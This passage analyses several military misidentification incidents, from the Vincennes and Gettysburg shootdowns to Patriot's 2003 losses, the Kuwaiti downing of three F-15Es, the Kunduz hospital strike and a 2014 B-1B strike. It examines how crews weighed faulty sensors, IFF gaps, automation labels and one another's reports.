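As the aircraft approached, the tactical information coordinator used every pause on the circuit to report on it, and by the end he was shouting that it was descending and speeding up. The force air warfare officer passed this to Rogers as fact. The officer could have seen on the readout in front of him that the aircraft was climbing, but he testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people." Crist criticized him for relying on one or two petty officers. The error came from juniors who spoke confidently and a senior officer who trusted them, whereas the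 authority gradient usually explains why juniors stay silent. The medical experts on the inquiry also thought the coordinator had taken on a leading role because he considered his own supervisor weak.

Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal." Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not decisive. The timing partly supports Crowe. The coordinator testified that he reported a descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at nine, but the aircraft was still 12 miles away five seconds before Rogers turned the key. If he remembered the ranges correctly, his first report came almost at the moment of the decision. But the force air warfare officer recalled continuous reports of declining altitude, and Crowe himself placed the first report 20 to 30 seconds before the order to fire.

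The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had its own radar and IFF readings. One of its watchstanders read a Mode III code of 6707 and an altitude of 7,000 feet, and concluded the aircraft was a "HAJ" flight, the crews' name for a regular Iranian service across the Gulf. He and another watchstander recalled reporting this to their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another man on the Sides remembered growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

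The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft no threat because of how far from his ship it would pass, an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. This judgment is weaker evidence than the watchstanders' identification, since he could have judged a real F-14 passing his ship the same way. The Sides was by then under Rogers's tactical control, but the timeline contains no message telling the Vincennes about either assessment. The crew of the Sides instead broadcast a challenge to the aircraft.

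No one outside the Vincennes could have corrected its misidentification of the airliner. The Montgomery's radar never detected the airliner. An E-2C radar aircraft from the carrier USS Forrestal had joined the ships' data network, but its sensors never detected it either. The task force commander agreed to the engagement based on reports from the Vincennes that he had no time to verify.

### Scenario fulfillment and its rivals

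Several people remembered the aircraft descending, though it never did. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They suggested scenario fulfillment, an unconscious distortion of information to fit a story a person already believes. The coordinator believed that an F-14 was flying toward the ship and ignoring warnings. He might have expected an attacking aircraft to descend and accelerate next, and under stress he could have perceived and reported this even though his readout showed the opposite.

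Expectation here changes what people perceive as well as what they already thought likely, so even accurate data may not correct the mistake. The coordinator's conduct fits this in one respect, since he kept the F-14 identification when his own IFF check returned only Mode III. But the medical team arrived after the formal hearings had closed and was explaining an error that everyone already knew about. Fogarty wrote only that the coordinator "appears" to have distorted the data.

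Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator might have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or misread his display and swapped the two. As the aircraft approached, its range dropped from 15 miles to 14, 13 and 12. A listener who had missed the start of the message could have taken these numbers for thousands of feet.

Track numbers may also have caused confusion. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, then adopted 4131, the number the Sides had given it. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. A console operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although it never went much above 380. Fogarty ruled out a track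 mix-up because no other aircraft shared the number 4131. Someone could still have checked the old number by mistake, but the timeline does not show anyone passing on the wrong figures.

Errors of memory can explain part of the rest. One crew member recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, and the falling airliner did pass through that point, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. He remembered a real reading but placed it before the shot. Crowe noted that three others had supported the coordinator's account, but that it was unclear whether they had reached it independently. They had shared voice circuits that morning and had a strong reason afterwards to remember a diving aircraft, so four matching memories are much weaker evidence than four separate readings.

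Nearly ten hours after the launch, the ship's official message still mistakenly described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, faster than 500 miles per hour and outside its usual corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty's findings contradicted him on all three points. Crowe then reviewed Fogarty's report, including errors he had himself repeated in public, and argued that the errors had not been critical.

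### Had the system identified an airliner?

The investigation does not support the claim, made in some recent papers on automation, that the Vincennes crew overrode a combat system that had correctly identified an airliner. Crowe wrote that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type and that people still had to judge it. Aegis tracked the airliner accurately and recorded a steady climb and a Mode III reply, which fit an airliner but could also have come from an F-14. The track was labeled "unknown assumed enemy" until a crew member changed the label to F-14.

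The Vincennes case is weak evidence of algorithm aversion because the crew had no automated identification to reject. They did override accurate altitude and speed data, which many of them could have checked on their own consoles. But they also trusted an instrument too much, since the F-14 label came from one unrepeated IFF reading. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used the system's data as his only source of tactical information, which is a narrower claim than saying the system had identified the aircraft.

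### The Gettysburg and the returning F/A-18s

The Gettysburg crew had much poorer data. The cruiser was responsible for air defense for a strike group led by the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which, according to Janes, had entered the Red Sea about a week before the shootdown. On December 21, 2024, the group launched its first strikes against Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crews expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, as TWZ reported in *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

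The Navy released its Gettysburg investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions, so the public record lacks the kind of second-by-second data available for the Vincennes. Air Force Times reports that confusion began with planning, when the carrier's air wing wrote an air defense briefing that the air and missile defense commander had not fully approved and that did not reach every unit. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share positions, then failed from about 18:00 until just after 21:00 GMT. Commanders switched strike aircraft to defending the group, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors with concerns.

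IFF was the more important failure. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that, according to investigators, the system intermittently showed out-of-date replies, did not display the encrypted Mode 5, and did not match replies to tracks on the ships' shared radar network. Watchstanders had seen such faults for weeks, but nobody properly reported them up the chain of command. A senior officer later said the problem affected other ships too.

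The Gettysburg's watch changed as the aircraft returned to the Truman. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction and saw the jets as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly. Observers on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew had reduced radar coverage while the ship's own helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The crew then mistook the returning jets for cruise missiles.

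The new operators could not interpret the missing replies correctly without knowing about the fault. With the invented figures used earlier, a friendly aircraft fails to reply one time in ten, so a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of 9.9 in favor of hostile. If a fault on the ship hides the replies of eight friendly aircraft in ten, the ratio drops to about 1.2, and an "unknown" on the screen is almost no evidence that the aircraft is hostile. The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed made matters worse by removing the most likely innocent explanation.

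### Two missiles and almost five minutes

The crew fired two missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT, early on December 22 in the Red Sea. The first jet was an F/A-18F set up as a refueling tanker. Its pilot and weapon systems officer watched the missile launch and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered both.

The second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, was about to land. Its pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The Washington Times reports that this missile deactivated before impact, but according to the crew's accounts in the other reports, it hit or exploded in the water. The Gettysburg crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

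The strike group's staff lawyer, who was not aboard the Gettysburg, noticed almost at once, at 23:25, that "blue tracks," the marking for friendly aircraft, were on what others had identified as an enemy missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The staff's battle watch captain, the officer on duty who could have intervened, then gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information.

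A prompt order would probably have come too late for the first jet, and it could have prevented the second launch only if it took effect within about a minute. It would have mattered most for the third jet, but the published accounts do not explain why the crew held fire on it. An E-2D radar aircraft was overhead, but its radar had problems, and none of these accounts describes what its crew could see. The lawyer's observation is therefore the clearest evidence of a correct picture, and investigators date it to the minute the shooting began.

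### What the Navy found about the captain and his team

The investigators wrote that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found it wrong given all the information available to the crew. They also found that people at several levels had missed warning signs, failed to voice concerns and relied too much on the ship's technology.

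U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: little integrated training between the ship and the strike group, no "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for watchstanders correcting one another, including their seniors. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A strike group official told investigators he would have liked more than two days of joint training at sea, because the crews never had time to find out what did not work and try something else.

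These findings do not show that rank kept anyone quiet. The lack of backup could mean that a sailor doubted the target and said nothing, or that nobody doubted it, and the Navy's redactions make it hard to tell which. The new operators more likely had no doubts, because they did not know that IFF was failing. Other watchstanders did know, but no handover passed on their knowledge. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also blamed himself. He wrote that an accurate assessment of the group's accumulated risks would have encouraged "a questioning attitude" and better backup.

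### Good data overridden, bad data trusted

The Vincennes crew had accurate instruments but believed its own mistaken reports. The Gettysburg crew, whose instruments were failing, took a missing identification at face value and overlooked other signs that the jets were friendly. By Fogarty's reasoning, a standing order to follow the combat system might have saved the airliner, but it would not have protected the F/A-18s. Telling crews to distrust the system would have suited the Gettysburg but made the error on the Vincennes even more likely.

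In both cases, a check independent of the original source of error could have helped. The force air warfare officer on the Vincennes needed only to look at his own altitude readout. The Gettysburg's team could have asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air, without relying on the cruiser's IFF. Neither check required a subordinate to overrule the captain, but both required someone to suspect that the first identification might be wrong. After 1988, the Navy funded research aimed at training crews to do this.

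The official verdicts on the two captains differ sharply. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information "available to and used by" him, and his superiors agreed. They gave weight to the gunfight, the few minutes he had, and the 1987 Iraqi attack on USS Stark, after which commanders had told captains not to wait to be shot at. The Gettysburg investigators judged the decision against all the information the crew had, and concluded that the captain could have understood the faults and compensated for them. He left the ship in January 2025, at the end of a standard two-year tour according to The Washington Times. The Navy has not published what discipline followed.

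Fogarty would have found it much harder to call Rogers's decision prudent under the Gettysburg standard, because consoles throughout the room were receiving data that showed a climb. Fogarty's own standard gives a captain little responsibility for reports he had no time to check, so it puts more weight on how the people around him gather and question those reports. Yet Fogarty found no negligence by any of them either.

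## Allied aircraft shot down by allies: Patriot in 2003 and Kuwait in 2026

US Army crews operating the Patriot missile system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq received identifications from the system, whereas the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had to work them out from displays and one another's reports. Patriot's radar and software track objects in the air and label them by type. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

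Patriot crews in the 2003 war were there to stop ballistic missiles, and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. They had no air defense role, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. Friendly aircraft were therefore at risk if the system mistook one for a missile.

### How a descending Tornado became a missile

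At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, Tornado ZG710, the second aircraft of a pair, was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet. The Royal Air Force (RAF) convened a Board of Inquiry, which had the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The UK Ministry of Defence published an account of the board's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

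The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen marked a track as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The track did not respond to an IFF query. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Board found that they had complied with the self-defense rules in force. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, but that interval may cover more than the time the crew had to decide.

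Patriot's software identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them just by starting its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

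The crew's IFF query was a weaker check than it appeared, because the missing reply was already one of the reasons for the label. Anyone who treated the label and the missing reply as two separate signs of an enemy was counting the same evidence twice. The missing reply was not strong evidence even on its own. The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV, the encrypted IFF mode, "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

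The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power in a way that gave no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested Mode IV before engine start and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. Aircraft returning without IFF had a procedure to follow, but the crew could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

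The battery's Mode IV interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode I, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board held that the missing codes made the accident more likely. That is true if the Tornado's fault affected only Mode IV, but a complete loss of power would have disabled Mode I as well.

Information that did not depend on the Tornado's transponder would have been a better safeguard. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The Board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. Waiting would probably have helped too, since the system would have reclassified the track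 as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, without concentrating on how to recognize false alarms.

This is the best-documented case of a crew acting on a wrong automatic classification, and it fits the definition of automation bias. It is less clear that the crew ignored contrary information, because they had no contrary display to consult, unlike the officers on the Vincennes. Nobody can say whether they would have held fire if the same track had appeared without a label, and only an experiment can make that comparison. The Board's evidence does establish that the Army had taught its crews to trust the system too much.

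### A rare error among rarer targets

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, while Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties, but those two made up nearly a fifth of its 11 engagements. A crew could be right that the system hardly ever harmed a friendly aircraft and still badly misjudge how likely a given target was to be an enemy.

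The Army valued automatic operation because of Patriot's success against missiles. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and no Iraqi missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board considered a largely automatic system necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

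### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot for the Army since the late 1970s and led its study of the human side of the 2003 shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he says he believes commanders wanted a second look at each target before a launch.

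According to Hawley, radar interference in the F/A-18 case produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who supervised engagements from the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor was a newer type that switches on its own seeker near the target. It found no ballistic missile but did find the F/A-18 that Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) reported that he died instantly.

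The Patriot crews had not been trying to identify White's aircraft, so they did not misidentify it. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. A valid IFF reply from it would probably have changed nothing, because the crew were concerned with a different object. The case is therefore weaker evidence than the Tornado case that crews trust a label, but better evidence that operators can lose track of what an automatic system will do next. Commanders had added a human decision before each launch, but the person responsible for it did not realize they were making it.

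An Army board of inquiry recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley called this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what they were trained to do. He does not describe the board's evidence, so readers cannot judge from his account whether a trained operator should have noticed it in time. Both sides could be right if the screens showed signs that the track was false but the Army had not taught its operators to recognize them.

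### Hawley's case against training people to monitor

When Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked for help in 2004, he described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks this job is close to impossible. Automation moves the operator from controlling the engagement to supervising a machine that controls it. People are poor at staying alert for long periods when nothing happens, and slow to rebuild their understanding of a situation when something does. They also lose skills they rarely use. An operator who seldom classifies a track unaided is poorly prepared to recognize the one track in thousands that the software misclassifies.

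Hawley therefore argues that a highly automated system needs operators with more expertise than a manual one does. But after Patriot's use against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army confident in the automatic mode, it reduced its Patriot crews' experience level and training. Crews qualified by carrying out set procedures, an approach that the Army's own board later criticized as "rote drills." Hawley wanted trainees to face difficult and ambiguous cases until they learned when to trust the system and when to check it. Lee and See would call this improving the specificity of trust. Without such training, Hawley argues, a person at the console controls the system in name only.

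Hawley had made much of this argument in an unpublished 1992 paper. He says a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. This is his own anecdote about his own work, and he concedes that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error that will occur far better than their number or timing, which makes such a warning hard to disprove. The RAF Board and the Defense Science Board agree with him that crews had learned to trust the system too readily, but all three drew on Army evidence, so they are not fully independent.

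There are serious objections to treating training as the main explanation. The Defense Science Board listed training and automatic operation third among the shortfalls it found, after IFF and the lack of a shared air picture. In the Tornado case, a more skeptical crew would still have had a track that gave no IFF response, a minute to decide and no way to check further. Hawley also accepts that people do not have time to control ballistic missile engagements step by step, and that in a mass attack, operators who trusted the system too little could lose the battle by interfering.

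Hawley asks for better-trained supervisors, but he also writes that expecting reliable human supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects unreasonable, and that he is no longer sure what adequate training for it would be. If so, training can only reduce the problem, and limits on when the system may fire matter more. The Air Force imposed such a limit after the F/A-18 shootdown by withdrawing Patriot units' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defense. Patriot units did not fire again in that war. Hawley thinks the restriction took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one.

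The Army later taught trainees how to question Patriot's classifications, using incidents like those of 2003. As of 2017, Hawley still saw similar errors in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Shortly after 7 a.m. local time on March 2, 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said the same day, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot the aircraft down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It said Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and the cause was under investigation.

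The command did not specify whether "air defenses" meant missile batteries or fighters, and people at first blamed missile batteries. The Wall Street Journal then reported that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) attributes the story to three people familiar with initial reports, who said the pilot fired three missiles. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) mentions a single unnamed US official. TWZ said it could not independently confirm the report.

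Outlets that repeat the Journal's story add no evidence to it, just as a wingman who echoes his lead's call adds none. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* does add evidence because it cites its own unnamed sources, although the same officials may have spoken to both publications. Those sources suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and said that surface-to-air fire was no longer the leading theory. Central Command declined to comment on the Kuwaiti aircraft. A week after the shootdown, Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026), a Dutch aviation report, still described investigators as looking into ground-based systems too.

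The visible damage suggests that a fighter shot down the aircraft. Video shows one F-15E falling with its engines on fire and both vertical tails missing. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested shots from behind, probably with heat-seeking missiles carrying fairly small warheads. TWZ drew the same inference but did not rule out a ground-launched missile. There was no video of the other two aircraft being hit.

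None of this explains why anyone identified the F-15Es as hostile. The former pilot called the incident "perplexing," because a pilot defending airspace should first query an unknown aircraft by IFF and then, if he gets no friendly reply, go and look. He thought an F-15E was hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. He also said a silent transponder would not justify a shot without some sign of hostile intent, but that depends on rules of engagement that Kuwait has not made public.

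The mistake may have begun before the pilot saw anything. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian account that takes the Journal's story from another newspaper, says that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar, and that the pilot misidentified them. He could have accepted a controller's label, made his own mistake, or done both. The published accounts do not establish whether the F-15Es' transponders were working, whether the pilot queried them, how close he came, or who authorized him to fire. They also do not connect the misidentification to artificial intelligence, so claims that AI was to blame are speculation.

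Kuwaiti crews had reason to expect an attack. The previous day, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded before it hit, according to an Army report that the Associated Press obtained, described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). After an undetected attack, crews might well have needed less evidence before firing, but no investigator has said that this happened.

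In late September 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that figures gathered by the Congressional Research Service listed the three aircraft as friendly fire losses. The misidentification had still not been publicly explained. Such a delay is not unusual, as the inquiry into the Tornado took 12 months, according to the UK Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*.

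### Allies who do not share a picture

Two organizations shared responsibility for the airspace in which the Tornado was flying. The land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's Patriot units, while an air operations center in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defense. Each had liaison staff with the other, but the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, which the Tornado followed, did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

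Such failures also happen within one country's forces. White's F/A-18 was American, and in the same war a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. In December 2026, the US military was investigating whether an American fighter had shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reported that officials had not ruled out hostile fire or mechanical failure. One official told CNN that near misses between friendly forces were common there because fighters have to get close to drones and missiles in flight, which makes it "hard to tell what's what."

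The Defense Science Board blamed the connections between systems. In 2003, Patriot, AWACS and Aegis lacked the links to share data and the ability to match tracks from different sensors, though planners tended to assume they had both. Shared data could have provided evidence that the Tornado was friendly without relying on its transponder, and other radars could have shown that there was no ballistic missile in the F/A-18 case.

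Press accounts do not say whether the Kuwaiti F/A-18s had the equipment and keys to read American IFF. If they did not, no American aircraft would have appeared to reply, so the lack of a reply could not have helped the pilots tell friend from foe. If the two forces shared a data network, a link that passed on radar tracks and flight plans could have exposed a mistake, whereas one that passed on only the word "hostile" would have spread it. Building a link that shares the fuller data is hard even within one country. Behrens, a US Army air defense colonel, writes that the American services still "struggle to achieve system, doctrinal and organizational interoperability" among themselves.

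## Attacks on ground targets in which sensors and eyes disagreed

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and no view of the aircraft. Aircrews attacking ground targets often have much longer, and they can watch the place they are about to hit. They also receive coordinates, marker signals and spoken descriptions, and must match them all to one spot on the ground. US crews got this wrong when they attacked a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, their own side's soldiers in Afghanistan in 2014 and British vehicles in Iraq in 2003.

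### Kunduz, 2015: the coordinates and the wrong compound

On October 3, 2015, a US AC-130U gunship, a transport aircraft armed with cannon that its crew fires while circling the target, attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières). The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes, then fired 211 rounds at it over the next 30 minutes. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016) reported 42 dead. Investigators had recordings of the crew's radio, intercom and video, but the released report blacks out names and many of the times.

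The Taliban had captured the city five days earlier. That night, Afghan troops planned to seize a compound of the National Directorate of Security, the Afghan intelligence service. The US ground commander supporting them was about 500 meters from the compound and could not see it. He got its coordinates from the Afghans, and his joint terminal attack controller, who directs aircraft for a ground unit, radioed the coordinates to the gunship.

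Defensive measures the crew took earlier that night to avoid a surface-to-air threat had made their sensors less precise. When the operator of the television camera entered the coordinates, the camera pointed to the middle of a field. He searched nearby and found a large complex about 300 meters away, which was the hospital. The intelligence compound, the correct target, was about as far from the field, at 329 meters, but the crew had noticed only the hospital. The fire control officer moved the stored target to the hospital, "since that's most likely what it is."

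The navigator asked the controller whether a large complex 300 meters southwest of the coordinates was the target. The controller asked the ground commander, who asked the Afghans, and confirmation came back in 15 seconds. None of them could see which complex the navigator meant. The crew did not read out the complex's coordinates, which anyone on the ground could have compared with the original ones.

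The gunship then moved directly over the city, where its sensors were more accurate, and the camera operator entered the coordinates again. This time the camera settled on the intelligence compound. He told the crew that he was looking at a large, hardened structure that might be a prison. Before they declared anyone hostile, he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound." The navigator replied "Copy," which acknowledged the concern without answering it, and the pilot, who was on the same intercom channel, did not respond. Captain Rogers had similarly raised his hand to acknowledge the officer on the Vincennes who suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner.

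The navigator asked the controller for a better description of the target, but he also told him that the coordinates had led to an open field. That information was out of date, because the coordinates now led to another large compound. If the navigator had said so, the ground team would have learned that there were two possible targets.

The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched main gate on the north side. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan noted that this was typical of an Afghan city, so the walls and buildings did little to distinguish the two compounds. The gate's location matched the hospital, which had a covered vehicle entrance on its north side, rather than the intended target, the intelligence compound, whose only vehicle gate was on the south. The crew discussed whether a covered entrance could count as arched and decided that it could. One of them later wrote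 that they had known with "100% certainty" that they were watching the target.

The coordinates were therefore right and the description was wrong, but the crew followed the description. This was less careless than it may sound, because they had checked a specific detail, the gate. They erred by treating the match as settling the conflict without ever asking the people on the ground about it.

### Who thought the hospital was hostile, and why

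When the navigator reported nine men in the compound, the controller immediately replied that the Taliban controlled it and the nine were therefore hostile. The ground commander had heard this from the Afghans. The crew had seen no weapons, only people walking or sitting, and the hospital was well lit. An interviewee whose role is redacted in the report told investigators that, in his experience, insurgents act normally when an AC-130 is overhead. If so, ordinary behavior would not be evidence of innocence.

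Later, the controller asked the crew to "soften the target," and they were unsure what he meant. As they discussed it, the navigator said, "you've already confirmed that this prison complex is hostile," apparently meaning the ground team. But the ground team could not see the complex. The ground commander believed that the crew's observations matched what the Afghans had told him. The crew and the ground team each took the other's agreement as support, though the crew were looking at a different compound from the one the Afghans were describing.

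The ground commander told investigators he had believed that the Afghan convoy was under fire near its target, citing the sound of automatic gunfire and the convoy's position on his tracking display. The investigators found his account implausible because the convoy was still about nine kilometers away and the gunship's infrared operator had watched it without seeing any attack. The controller referred to the place "that your sensor is on right now," which made the crew think he could see their video. His team was short of batteries, apparently for the equipment they needed to view it.

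*Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) describes a crew that could not believe this was the right building and repeatedly asked for confirmation. The recordings only partly support this. The camera operator plainly doubted the location, but most of the later questions were about what the crew was allowed to shoot and with which weapons. Shortly before firing, the navigator asked the controller to confirm that the target was the T-shaped building. The controller agreed, although neither he nor his commander had seen the building. Investigators faulted the navigator for asking leading questions, which the controller could answer without adding any information.

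### How the no-strike list arrived too late

In October 2014, US Central Command had entered the hospital in its no-strike database, which lists places that forces may not attack. MSF sent the hospital's coordinates again during the battle, and at least 35 people in the various headquarters received them by email before the strike. The ground commander acknowledged that he might have received them too.

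The gunship crew took off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing. A headquarters emailed the list to the aircraft's electronic warfare officer at 18:47 on October 2, but it had not reached his computer when the aircraft's data link failed at 21:09. Nobody checked whether he had it. General Joseph Votel, who headed Central Command, said the crew did not have the list because of the hurried launch, according to the Portland Press Herald. Investigators thought the crew should have radioed headquarters for it.

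The last chance to prevent the attack came about a minute before the first shot, when the electronic warfare officer radioed the target's coordinates to headquarters. The staff did not acknowledge them, read them back or plot them on a map. A drone that could have provided a second view was watching a prison in the south of the city, because the special operations headquarters thought the Afghans were going there.

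Firing began at 02:08. At 02:19, MSF's country representative telephoned to say that an airstrike was hitting the hospital. A headquarters officer then radioed the crew and asked whether they were affecting the "Kunduz Trauma Center to the south." The crew answered that all their fire was in and around the T-shaped building, not realizing that this was the trauma center. They stopped firing at 02:38. Checking the no-strike list would have worked only if somebody had compared it with the coordinates the guns were aimed at, which only the crew knew until the minute before firing.

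The investigators found leadership failures at many levels and concluded that the ground commander had no authority for the strike and no positive identification of a threat. They wrote that the navigator "ignored an accurate target grid location in favor of a vaguely described compound," and that the crew's failure to question orders that did not fit their own observations led to a violation of the law of armed conflict. JURIST's *US report* (2016) says that Central Command did not consider the strike a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. A Central Command summary quoted by Gawker also blamed equipment failures and fatigue. Equipment failures and fatigue help explain why the crew started with poor information, but not why nobody acted on the camera operator's second look.

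### The B-1B strike, 2014: looking for lights with the wrong camera

On June 9, 2014, the crew of a US B-1B bomber dropped two 500-pound bombs on a ridge in southern Afghanistan and killed five American soldiers and one Afghan. The soldiers had finished an operation and were waiting for helicopters when insurgents fired on them. The Washington Times (2015) reported that nobody had briefed the crew to expect to drop bombs that night.

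The American soldiers wore infrared strobes, flashing lights visible through night-vision goggles but not to the naked eye. The bomber's Sniper pod, a camera system for finding and aiming at targets, could not detect the strobes, but everyone on the ground and in the bomber assumed that it could.

Air Force Times' *B-1B bombs killed U.S. soldiers after location mix-up* (2014) describes how six of the soldiers climbed to higher ground to attack the insurgents. At 7:54 p.m., the bomber crew reported muzzle flashes about 200 meters from a friendly position. The controller on the ground told the crew that friendly troops had strobes and that places without strobes were enemy positions. He asked whether they could see any strobes on the ridgeline. The crew replied, "Negative IR strobes," and he began the formal request for a strike.

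His rule would have been sound with a sensor that could see strobes. The pod could not, so the crew would have seen none whether the people on the ridge were friends or enemies. Seeing none therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed anyone's estimate of who they were. Yet The Washington Times (2014) quotes the investigation as finding that the ground team chose the target "based solely" on the absence of strobes. The pod missed every strobe, whereas the faulty IFF on the Gettysburg had missed friendly replies only some of the time.

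A pilot also looked with night-vision goggles, the only equipment aboard that could detect the strobes. But the bomber was flying too high for them to work, The Washington Times (2015) reports. Neither device could have shown strobes at that distance, yet their matching results could easily be mistaken for an independent check.

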